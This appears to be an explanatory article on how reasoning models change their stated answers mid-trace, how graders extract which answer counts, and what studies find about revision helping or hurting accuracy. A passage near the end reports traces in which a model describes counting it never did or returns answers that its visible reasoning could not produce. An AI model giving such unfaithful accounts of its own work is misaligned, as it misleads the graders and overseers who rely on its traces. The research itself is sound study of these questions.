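# Changed answers in AI reasoning traces, and how evaluators decide which answer counts

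## What does it mean for a model to change its answer partway through?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working on a problem before it replies. The working can run to thousands of words and often contains more than one answer. The model states a result, rechecks it, and sometimes replaces it with a different one. These changes are relevant to whether longer working makes models more accurate. They also complicate grading, because a program that marks answers right or wrong has to pick one of the stated answers as the model's.

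### Traces, responses and candidate answers

The *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its reply to the user. The *final response* is the reply that the user sees. The model produces both in the same way, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and only markers in the text separate them. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) prints its training template, which has the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The programmer Armin Ronacher makes the same point with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which writes the same ordinary kind of text first into a channel named "analysis" and then into one named "final".

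Users of the big commercial systems rarely see a trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw trace. Developers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, nothing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy. A summary can leave out an answer that the model stated and then dropped, so outside researchers can count changed answers only in models that show the whole trace.

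Tool use makes it harder to separate the trace from the response. Models from both companies can reason again between tool calls, and OpenAI's can also send the user messages before the final answer. OpenAI recommends that developers label those messages "commentary" and the finished reply "final_answer", because without the labels an earlier message may be mistaken for the final answer.

A *candidate answer* is any point in a trace or response where the text states an answer to the question. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that most of the DeepSeek-R1 traces they read have the same structure. The model restates the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches an interim answer. It then reconsiders in one or more cycles, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before stating that it is confident and ending the trace. One example problem asks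 how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 of blue and half as much white. The model gets 3 almost at once, then derives 3 again several times. Another asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table when three of them want to sit together. The model first gets 720, which is correct, then 240 by another method, and 480 in the twentieth cycle.

To find candidate answers in thousands of traces, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a second language model to mark each line that derived the quantity the question asks for. This extractor only has to recognize what an answer would look like, not solve the problem. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates it marked in a sample of 100 traces. This is good evidence that the marked lines really were candidate answers, but somewhat weaker evidence that the extractor found them all.

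Changes of answer are probably easier to identify in mathematics than in chemistry. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to traces about chemical reactions, where a model writes down intermediates and by-products as well as the product it is looking for. In traces with at least one change of structure, the last structure extracted matched the final answer only 36% to 69% of the time, depending on the training stage and the prompt. Many of these apparent changes of answer may be the model working through the steps of a reaction.

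*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) avoids searching for stated answers by cutting a trace at checkpoints and forcing the model to answer immediately. This yields an answer even where the model had not yet stated one. But the number of traces that count as right early and wrong at the end then depends on how often the experimenter forces an answer.

### The five transitions

A *reflection* is the text between one candidate answer and the next, whether or not the answer changes. Kang and colleagues compare every candidate with the correct answer and sort reflections into five types of transition, based on the candidates before and after each one.

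| From | To | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Reflection without revision |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Reflection without revision |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective revision |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Revision |
| Right | Wrong | Revision, and possibly answer loss |

A *revision* is a reflection after which the candidate answer is different, and a *corrective revision* goes from a wrong answer to a right one. Kang and colleagues call the first two rows "confirmatory". Comparisons must account for notation, since one half and 0.5 are the same answer. The chemistry study converts every molecule to a standard written form for this reason.

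An attempt shows *answer loss* if the model held the right answer at some point and ended with a wrong one. Every such attempt contains a right-to-wrong transition, but not every right-to-wrong transition leads to answer loss, because the model can drop the right answer and come back to it.

Each candidate answer can be scored 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three of the five transitions leave the score unchanged, so the last candidate's score minus the first one's equals the number of wrong-to-right transitions minus the number of right-to-wrong ones. Over a set of traces, reflection raises accuracy only if corrections outnumber losses of the right answer, so a count of corrections alone doesn't show whether accuracy rose.

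### An example

Take the question of how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A short trace might run:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so 33 + 20 = 53. Wait, that counts the multiples of 15 twice. There are 6 of those, so it's 47. Let me check: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

The candidate answers are 53, 47 and 47. The numbers 33, 20 and 6 are intermediate results, because none answers the question. The three candidates make two transitions, first from wrong to right (53 to 47), which is a corrective revision, and then from right to right (47 to 47).

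Small changes to the trace would produce the other three transitions. If the model had added 33 and 20 again and still got 53, the transition would be wrong to the same wrong answer. If it had spotted the double counting but found only 5 multiples of 15, it would have moved from 53 to 48, which is wrong to a different wrong answer. If it had reached 47, then decided the subtraction was a mistake and gone back to 53, that last step would be right to wrong. If the model stopped there, it would be a case of answer loss.

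The closing check in the trace may be a real one that would have caught an error, or it may only be worded like a check. *Cosmetic revision* is text that sounds like reconsideration but does not affect the answer. The term has three senses, which a later section separates.

With the trace finished, the model could reply with 47 and nothing else. It could also carry the history over into the final response:

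> The answer is 53. Actually, multiples of 15 are counted twice, so the answer is 47. (There are 6 such multiples.)

Graders can read this reply differently. A *grader* is a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong against a reference. It first has to pick out the answer to score from the response, a step called *answer extraction*. A *monitor* reads traces or actions and flags unwanted behavior. It can run into a similar problem when a model writes down a plan and then rejects it.

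### How training rewards the last answer

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *outcome-reward RL*, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and the grader is called a *verifier*. DeepSeek came close to a pure outcome reward when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, by rewarding correct answers and, with equal weight, the use of the tags around the reasoning. Under a pure outcome reward, if the correct answer is 47, a trace that changes from 53 to 47 gets the same reward as one that reaches 47 directly, and a trace that changes from 47 to 53 gets none.

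Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is the RL method DeepSeek used. The model writes a group of *G* responses to one question, each response *i* receives a reward *r*, and training compares that reward with the group's average. The result is the response's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

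Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group favors no response over another. (Implementations add a small constant below the line so as not to divide by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does.)

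With an outcome reward, every token in a response gets that response's advantage. In the trace above, the mistaken 53, the word "Wait" and the correct 47 would all get the same advantage, with nothing extra for the correction itself. Training favors revision only to the extent that responses containing it are correct more often than the others in their group.

### Revising unprompted, and revising on request

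"Self-correction" can mean two different things. A model may revise its answer within one generation, without intervention, as in the 53 and 47 trace. Or it may finish a response, receive a second prompt telling it to review the answer, and answer again. The second prompt is new input and may itself suggest that something is wrong, but the experimenter gets two separate responses and doesn't have to search a trace for candidate answers.

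Researchers use the word "intrinsic" differently. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use "intrinsic self-correction" for any revision without outside feedback, and they tested revision after further prompts. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) use "intrinsic" only for changes that arise within a response, and call a change "extrinsic" when the experimenter triggers it with an added cue.

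Huang and colleagues prompted models to answer, criticize their answers, and answer again in light of the criticism, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5's changed little on GSM8K, from 75.9% to 74.7%, but it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

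Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had ended the review as soon as the answer matched the reference, so a right answer could never change to a wrong one. With this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Without it, the model has to judge for itself whether its answer is right, and they concluded that the models could not do this properly.

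The GPT-4 and Llama 2 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's decline on GSM8K is a difference of 13 questions. Llama 2's is 51, which is harder to attribute to chance. More importantly, none of these systems was a reasoning model, and none had gone through the kind of RL that came later, so the result may not apply to revision inside a long trace.

### The "aha moment"

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its account of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by training the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment" during training, which the original text, reprinted in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), describes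 as a phase in which the model learned to spend more thinking time on a problem by re-evaluating its approach.

The evidence shown was one trace from an intermediate version of the model, working on an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides, rearranges, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again. DeepSeek printed the trace with gaps, and the printed parts contain no candidate answer before or after the "aha", so the excerpt does not show a revision. At most it shows a *reasoning shift*, a visible change of method or hypothesis in a trace, with or without a candidate answer before it. Even that is doubtful, because the algebra after the "aha" begins the same way as the algebra before it.

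The claim changed in later versions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in September 2025, defines the aha moment by a sudden increase in the word "wait" during reflections. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model in response to peer reviewers' comments.

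The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* adds counts of ten words that three experts had picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". These words became five to seven times as frequent over the course of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length, and responses became much longer, which may account for part of the spike. The counts also don't show whether a "wait" came before a corrective revision, a repeated derivation of the same number, or a switch away from a right answer.

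Still, many readers took R1-Zero as a sign that RL on final answers alone could teach a model to catch its own mistakes, which Huang and colleagues had found models could not do when asked. Later sections report what researchers have found since, including whether changing course improves the answer and how much of the behavior was already in the base model, a question that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) raised within months.

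## How often does a model change an answer it has already stated?

In the counts so far, models do not often change an answer they have already stated. In the largest survey, by Kang and colleagues, more than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was. But a trace usually contains several reflections, so the share of traces with a changed answer is higher than the share of reflections that change one. Other researchers count different things, such as repeated wording, checks of intermediate steps, or edits to a program, so their percentages can't be compared without knowing what each is a percentage of.

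### Eight models on mathematics problems

Kang and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four were trained with reinforcement learning (RL), including gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528. The other four were trained by distillation, which uses text from a stronger model. The problems came from five benchmarks: Math500 (the easiest), the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME, the hardest), Olympiad Bench, and AMC, a set of problems from another American competition.

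Each AIME edition has only 30 problems, so every model attempted each of those problems 32 times. Of the 3,427 traces per model, 1,920 were on AIME problems, so the pooled percentages are weighted toward hard questions.

Kang and colleagues had people check the extractor's work, and they also tried two extracting models, each with two sets of instructions. All four combinations placed the first candidate at about the same point in the trace. This is reassuring about first candidates but a weaker test of whether the extractor finds later ones consistently.

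Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, and corrective revisions were mostly under 2% of the total. This pattern held for every model and benchmark.

The method raises the unchanged share because the extractor is instructed to record every line that presents an answer, even one that only repeats the answer in a box. If a trace ends with "so it's 47" and then "Final answer: 47", those two lines count as a right-to-right reflection, although the model reconsidered nothing in between. The 90% therefore partly measures how often models repeat themselves, and the share of actual reconsiderations that leave the answer unchanged could be lower.

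The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Qwen3-8B gained the most, going from 81.2% on its first candidates to 84.7% on its final answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest model, went from 89.1% to 90.6%.

These figures weight each benchmark equally, but the gains were uneven. Averaged over the eight models, final answers were more accurate than first candidates by about 6 points on Olympiad Bench and 4 on Math500, but by only 2 on AIME 2025 and 0.6 on AIME 2024. In three of the 40 model-benchmark pairs, final answers were less accurate than first ones.

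### Stopping at the first answer

If later text rarely changes the answer, cutting that text should reduce accuracy only slightly. Kang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. A second, much smaller model read the trace sentence by sentence and ended the reasoning as soon as it detected a candidate answer. This reduced token use by 29.9%, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

They then added another small model that read only the question and predicted whether reflection was likely to fix a mistake. If it was likely, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate. The saving shrank to 24.5% of tokens, and accuracy was 81.8%, which is 2.9 points below the uncut model. That loss is an average over the five benchmarks; it was 1.4 points on Math500 and 5.0 on AIME 2025. Other settings saved 12.0% of tokens with a one-point loss in accuracy, and 40.7% with an 8.1-point loss.

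Stopping at the first detected answer lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 that Qwen3-8B had gained from reflecting, but the two figures differ more on some individual benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the first candidate was right almost as often as the final answer (81.7% against 82.1%), yet stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The detector may have ended some traces before the model had answered. On Olympiad Bench, the stopped traces were right more often than the first candidates (76.9% against 72.7%). I would therefore treat the experiment as good evidence of how many tokens early stopping can save, but only rough evidence of what reflection contributes.

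### Easy and hard problems

Kang and colleagues found that six of the eight models they tested stated fewer candidate answers per trace on harder problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidates on Math500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025, and Magistral-Small-2506 averaged 9.3 and 4.0. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The first candidate also came later in the trace on hard problems.

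Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, using a different unit, the reflective step. They had GPT-5 label every step of a trace as reflective or not, with checks of both intermediate results and final answers counting as reflective. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the trace, and the share was highest on Math500 for all four models tested. For Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks of something the model had already derived, and roughly 85% to 95% of those rechecks found no error.

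The results for DeepSeek-R1 seem to show the opposite. Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination, the repeated re-examination of the same idea, by the share of five-word sequences that recur in a trace. This share was higher on harder mathematics problems, and the vocabulary was less varied. They also annotated 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and measured the length of each cycle of reconsideration. The first pass was typically the longest. Later cycles tended to get shorter, with a longer one about every fifth cycle, often where the model tried a new approach.

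None of these measurements counts changed answers. A model can repeat the same sentence about a seating plan ten times without stating an answer, and longer traces leave more room for repetition. The findings are compatible if models repeat their reasoning mostly before reaching an answer on hard problems and mostly after reaching one on easy problems.

### From reflections to traces

The sample that people checked had 426 candidates in 100 traces. That is 4.26 candidates per trace, and so about 3.26 transitions from one candidate to the next. Suppose that 8% of transitions change the answer, and that each transition is independent of the others. The share of traces with at least one change is then

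$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{3.26} \approx 0.24$$

So "8% of reflections change the answer" and "24% of traces contain a changed answer" could describe the same data. The 8% is an illustrative figure consistent with "over 90%" unchanged, and the 24% assumes that changes occur independently. If every trace had 3.26 transitions, the share of traces containing a change would be 8% if all the changes fell in traces that changed the answer at every transition, and 26% if no trace changed its answer more than once.

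In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen 3, Olmo 3 Think and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters. They counted "answer proposals", sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. The models made 5.7 to 10.2 proposals per trace on average, but only 11% to 16% of traces contained more than one distinct answer.

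Those numbers also give a minimum rate of change per transition. A trace with two distinct answers contains at least one change, and a trace with three contains at least two. Dividing these minimum changes by the number of transitions gives about 2% for Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 and 3% for the distilled model. The true rates are higher if models switch back and forth between the same two answers.

The data also suggest that answer changes are related to trace length. Olmo 3 made an average of 8.6 proposals in traces with one distinct answer, 16.8 in traces with two, and 26.6 in traces with three or more. Changing an answer may lead the model to check more, or checking more may give it more chances to change its answer, but these averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

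Cheng and colleagues use a stricter definition than Kang and colleagues. They leave out hedged guesses such as "maybe the answer is 5" and traces that never reached a final answer within the length limit. Both choices probably lower the number of changes they count, since a model that hedges or is still reasoning after 30,000 tokens seems more likely than most to have changed its answer. Their automatic labeling also missed about a fifth of the proposed answers that people had marked in mathematics traces, though it missed fewer on multiple-choice questions.

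When a proposed answer was not the last one in its trace, the next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar 52% to 62% of the time, depending on the model, but most of those interruptions led back to the same answer.

### Science questions

Two of the five benchmarks in that study go beyond mathematics. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers science and general knowledge. The counts that Cheng and colleagues give for each benchmark work out to the following shares of traces with more than one distinct answer:

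| Benchmark | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | R1 distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| OMEGA (harder math) | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| AIME 2026 | 5% | 4% | 14% |
| GPQA Diamond | 21% | 9% | 12% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 13% | 12% |

Olmo 3 changed its answer clearly more often on the two multiple-choice sets than on mathematics. The other two models did not show this difference, so it is too early to say that science questions lead to more changes. The AIME row is the least certain because it has only about 110 traces per model, from 30 problems.

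In chemistry, *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* reports at least one change of molecular structure in 7% to 11% of traces from an 8-billion-parameter model. That count includes intermediates, so the share with a changed answer is presumably lower. The low rate may also be due more to the model's training than to chemistry. Before training, the model used phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", in every trace. It then learned from a teacher's traces, only 11% of which contained such a phrase, and afterwards used them in 13% of its own.

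### Answers the model has not stated yet

The rate is much higher when experimenters force the model to answer partway through its reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of the trace. The forced answer changed at least once in 69% to 92% of traces on mathematics problems with numeric answers, depending on the model, and in 32% to 50% of traces on multiple-choice questions.

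These are changes in what the model would answer, not replacements of an answer it has written down. A model forced to give a number before doing any arithmetic has to guess, and moving from that guess to a calculated result counts as a change. Many of the changes were also brief. On the numeric problems, the models switched 7 to 14 times per trace on average, but about 1 to 3 times when Datta and colleagues counted only answers that persisted over several sentences.

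The study included two tasks that resemble parts of an agent's work. When a model had to choose one tool from a list, the forced choice changed in only 1% to 13% of traces. When it had to write a search query, the query changed in 12% to 47%, counting only new wordings that were no longer close in meaning to the old. The study's headline figure, that answers change in 32% of queries, is an average over all four tasks for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, so it depends on the mix of tasks.

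d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count something else again with their 6.31% rate of reasoning shifts, which the next section takes up: a shift needs a cue phrase and a change of plan, but no stated answer.

### Code and agents

A coding agent works in steps, reading files, editing them and running tests. Its nearest equivalent to a candidate answer is the patch, the set of changes it has made to the program so far. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) used three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in existing software. They saved the patch after every step and later ran each distinct patch against the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw.

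Among runs that reached a correct patch at some point, the first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The lowest rate was for Seed-OSS-36B on SWE-bench Pro, the hardest set, where the model took an average of 3.6 distinct patches to reach a correct one. The highest was for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, where it averaged 1.3.

So revision before the first success is common in code, more so than in the mathematics traces. This may be partly because early patches are often unfinished. An agent that has to change three files will fail the tests after changing one, even if that change is correct.

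In the main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch, and the agents spent most of these steps running tests and reading files. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 61% to 96% kept it correct to the end. In another 3% to 31%, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. In 1% to 8%, the agent broke the patch and submitted the broken version, which is answer loss.

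All of these percentages exclude runs that never reached a correct patch. For Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, those runs cover more than half of the 500 tasks. The percentages don't measure how often agents in those runs replaced one wrong patch with another, which is probably where the most revision would be found.

### What a summary hides

Two of the models in the coding study, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, are commercial systems whose raw traces outsiders cannot read. Cim and colleagues could still count GPT-6 Luna's patches, because its edits appear in the repository. Among the runs that reached a correct patch at some point, the first patch was correct in 80%, and 4% ended with a broken patch. These counts exclude any fix that the model considered but dropped before editing a file.

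Evaluators usually have nothing comparable to inspect for questions that end in a written answer. A summary can leave answers out, so they can't use it to count candidates, measure the share of reflections that changed one, or calculate the rate of answer loss. The changes that appear in a summary don't give a safe minimum either, because the summarizing model may present an intermediate result as an answer. Forced answering also fails, because the experimenter needs the raw trace in order to cut it.

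Marjanović and colleagues note that outside researchers could not study the traces of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in depth because OpenAI withheld them. The later surveys of stated and forced answers used open-weight models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Only the developers of the strongest current models can measure whether those models change their answers more or less often than the ones surveyed.

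A visible trace does not always show whether the model changed its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that had ended in a wrong answer on a counting task. In 434 of them, the number the model returned could not have come from the visible reasoning. In some, the model described counting without doing any. Some broke off, and some contradicted the answer that followed. In others, the model approved a number that had appeared before the counting began, which an extractor would record as an answer the model had checked and kept.

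## Is an answer more often right after the model changes course?

In Kang and colleagues' survey, final answers were right slightly more often than first ones. But traces in which a model visibly changes course are often less accurate than those in which it doesn't. Both findings can be true because models tend to change course when an attempt is already going badly.

### When revising pays off

Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right. Call the share of wrong first answers that the model turns into right ones the fix rate, *f*, and the share of right first answers that it turns into wrong ones the break rate, *b*. Accuracy after revision is then *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, and subtracting *p* leaves the change:

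$$\text{gain} = (1-p)f - pb$$

Suppose a model that revises its answers fixes a fraction *f* = 20% of the wrong ones and breaks a fraction *b* = 3% of the right ones. If 80% of its first answers are right, then out of every 100 answers it fixes 4 and breaks 2.4, so accuracy rises by 1.6 points. If 95% are right, it fixes 1 and breaks 2.85, so accuracy falls by 1.85 points. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy once first-answer accuracy passes *f*/(*f* + *b*), or about 87%.

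Revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate, *f*/*b*, is larger than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy before revision. That threshold is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. GPT-4 got 95.5% of its GSM8K answers right before Huang and colleagues asked it to review them, so it needed a fix rate more than 21 times its break rate to improve. Even if it was fairly good at detecting its mistakes, it could have lost accuracy by changing a few right answers to wrong ones.

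The two rates probably change with accuracy. A strong model's remaining errors are presumably harder to fix, which lowers *f*, though the model may also change its right answers less often. So researchers have to measure both rates for each model and benchmark. They can't get either rate by comparing traces with and without a change of course.

### A million traces

The biggest study of that kind is by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, released in January 2026 and revised in April. They trained small models with GRPO and collected more than a million traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 723,200 of them, in separate training runs on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. At each of 20 checkpoints, the model answered every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how random the sampling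 is. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B produced the rest, on mathematics only.

Their detector for reasoning shifts works in two stages. A program first looks for a cue such as "wait", "actually" or "this fails because". If it finds one, GPT-4o judges whether the model then revised its plan, for example by dropping a hypothesis, switching method or picking a new candidate. Doubtful cases count as no shift. The detector reads only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning.

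The human check of this detector covered only 20 traces. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of six volunteers 90% of the time, but pairs of volunteers agreed with each other only 70% of the time. The volunteers also had narrower instructions than the judge, because they were told to look for a change of method and ignore small arithmetic fixes. If a model notices that it has counted the multiples of 15 twice and changes its answer from 53 to 47, that might count as a shift under the judge's instructions but not under the volunteers'.

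An "aha moment", in their definition, is something stricter than a shift. It belongs to a problem and a checkpoint, not to a single trace, and it has to meet three conditions:

- at every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a threshold;
- at every earlier checkpoint, the share of its traces with a shift was below a threshold;
- at this checkpoint, traces with a shift are more accurate than all traces on the problem taken together, by more than a set margin.

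All three thresholds are one in eight by default. With eight samples per problem, that means no right answer and no shift at any earlier checkpoint, so very few problem-checkpoint pairs qualify. With the best thresholds found by a search in mathematics, between 0.05% and 0.57% of pairs passed, depending on the temperature.

The third condition is easier to meet by chance. In the paper's mathematics examples, only one of the eight traces contained a shift, and it happened to be the only correct one. The definition is a reasonable test of DeepSeek's account that a model suddenly learns to rethink during training, but a weak test of whether rethinking helps.

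### Where the shifts are

Shifts of any kind appeared in 6.31% of all traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one. That looks like a large penalty for changing course, but most of it comes from pooling three very different tasks:

| Task | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
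| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Multiplying out the table gives about 55,300 traces with a shift. Of these, 45,800 (83%) are attempts at Rush Hour puzzles, compared with only 41% of the traces without a shift. The model solved roughly 75 of its 320,000 Rush Hour attempts, so almost all of them were wrong whether or not it changed course.

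If the traces without a shift had the same mix of tasks as those with one, their accuracy would be about 5.2%, and the gap would shrink from 13.9 points to 2.6. The smaller gap isn't a good estimate of the harm either, because it is mostly an average over puzzles where a shift couldn't lower accuracy. It's better to look at one task at a time. Traces with a shift were right more often in crosswords, by 10.5 points, and less often in mathematics, by 18.35 points.

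Even within mathematics, a model may change course more on harder problems. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore fitted a regression with a separate term for each problem, which in effect compares attempts at the same problem. The gap fell to 8.3 points. It also fell for the larger models, from 37.9 to 8.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama 3.1-8B. So at least half of the raw gap in mathematics reflects which problems the models were working on. The crossword advantage shrank to 3.3 points, a difference that chance could explain.

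The size of the remaining penalty is uncertain, though its sign looks more trustworthy. Separate regressions at each temperature for Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a mathematics penalty of 6.2 points at the highest temperature and only 0.3 to 1.1 at the three lower ones. The overall estimate of 8.3 is larger than all four, which is odd.

### Bad attempts at the same problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't settle the question, because those attempts also differ. Some go smoothly, while in others the model makes an early mistake, runs into a contradiction and reconsiders.

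In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts at one problem, the model makes no early mistake in 80, never changes course in those, and gets 64 right. In the other 20 it goes wrong early. It notices the mistake in 10 of these, changes course, and gets 3 right. It doesn't notice in the other 10 and gets them all wrong. Accuracy is 30% in traces where the model changes course and 71% (64 of 90) in traces where it doesn't. But every attempt in which it changed course would otherwise have failed, so changing course raised accuracy in those attempts from 0 to 30%.

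The prompts in the study make this pattern more likely. The crossword prompt instructs the model to check its answer against the clue and, if any check fails, to start again with a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". The mathematics prompt instructs it to repeat its steps if it finds an error. A model that follows these instructions will shift mainly in attempts that have already failed a check.

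The mathematics prompt also sets a limit of 750 tokens, far less than a modern reasoning model uses. A model that changes method after 500 tokens has only 250 left to finish, so some of the shifted traces may be wrong because they ran out of tokens.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that traces ending in a right answer contain fewer backtracks than traces ending in a wrong one, for every model and benchmark tested. This held in almost all cases even when the traces were of similar length. Backtracks also tended to be longer in traces with right answers, which may mean that the model explored each alternative more thoroughly. Comparing traces of similar length removes some of the effect of problem difficulty, but not the effect of an early mistake that gave the model a reason to backtrack.

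### Later checkpoints and larger models

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that shifts became more useful as RL training went on. At the highest temperature, shifts went with lower accuracy in both mathematics and crosswords, and they did not become reliably helpful at any stage of training. But the runs were short and taught the models little. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy went from 31% to 35% in mathematics and barely rose above zero in Rush Hour. Longer training of a stronger model could still produce useful shifts.

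They also ran the detector on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of MATH-500 traces with a shift. In the main text, the share is 0.40% to 0.60% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.20% to 3.00% for GPT-4o. In the table it refers to, the share is 4.70% to 5.17% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.45% to 4.40% for GPT-4o. The table is probably correct, because it includes counts that match its percentages (188 of 4,000 traces is 4.70%) and the appendix repeats its figures. Pooled over temperatures, the counts come to about 5.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.7% for GPT-4o.

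For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on MATH-500 was 17% to 25% with a shift and 53% to 56% without one. The second range is surprisingly low, given that a later version of the model got 89.1% of its first candidates right in Kang and colleagues' survey, which included harder benchmarks. Something in the setup, perhaps a length limit, seems to have lowered the model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's traces are also often much longer than 4,096 characters, so the detector would have missed any late shift.

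### Asking for a second pass

In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the model to reconsider every completed answer, whether or not it would have done so unprompted. They queried it again with the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider", followed by an instruction to think step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

This design gives before-and-after pairs for every question, so the fix and break rates follow from the published counts:

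| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. A second attempt no better than the first would have produced about equal numbers of each, so this is a real improvement. But the model spoiled right answers at about the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, and it gained overall because two thirds of its first answers were wrong. At these rates, a model with about 51% of its first answers right would gain nothing. The crossword row is more extreme, since the model lost 62% of its right answers and still gained half a point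 because very few of its first answers were right.

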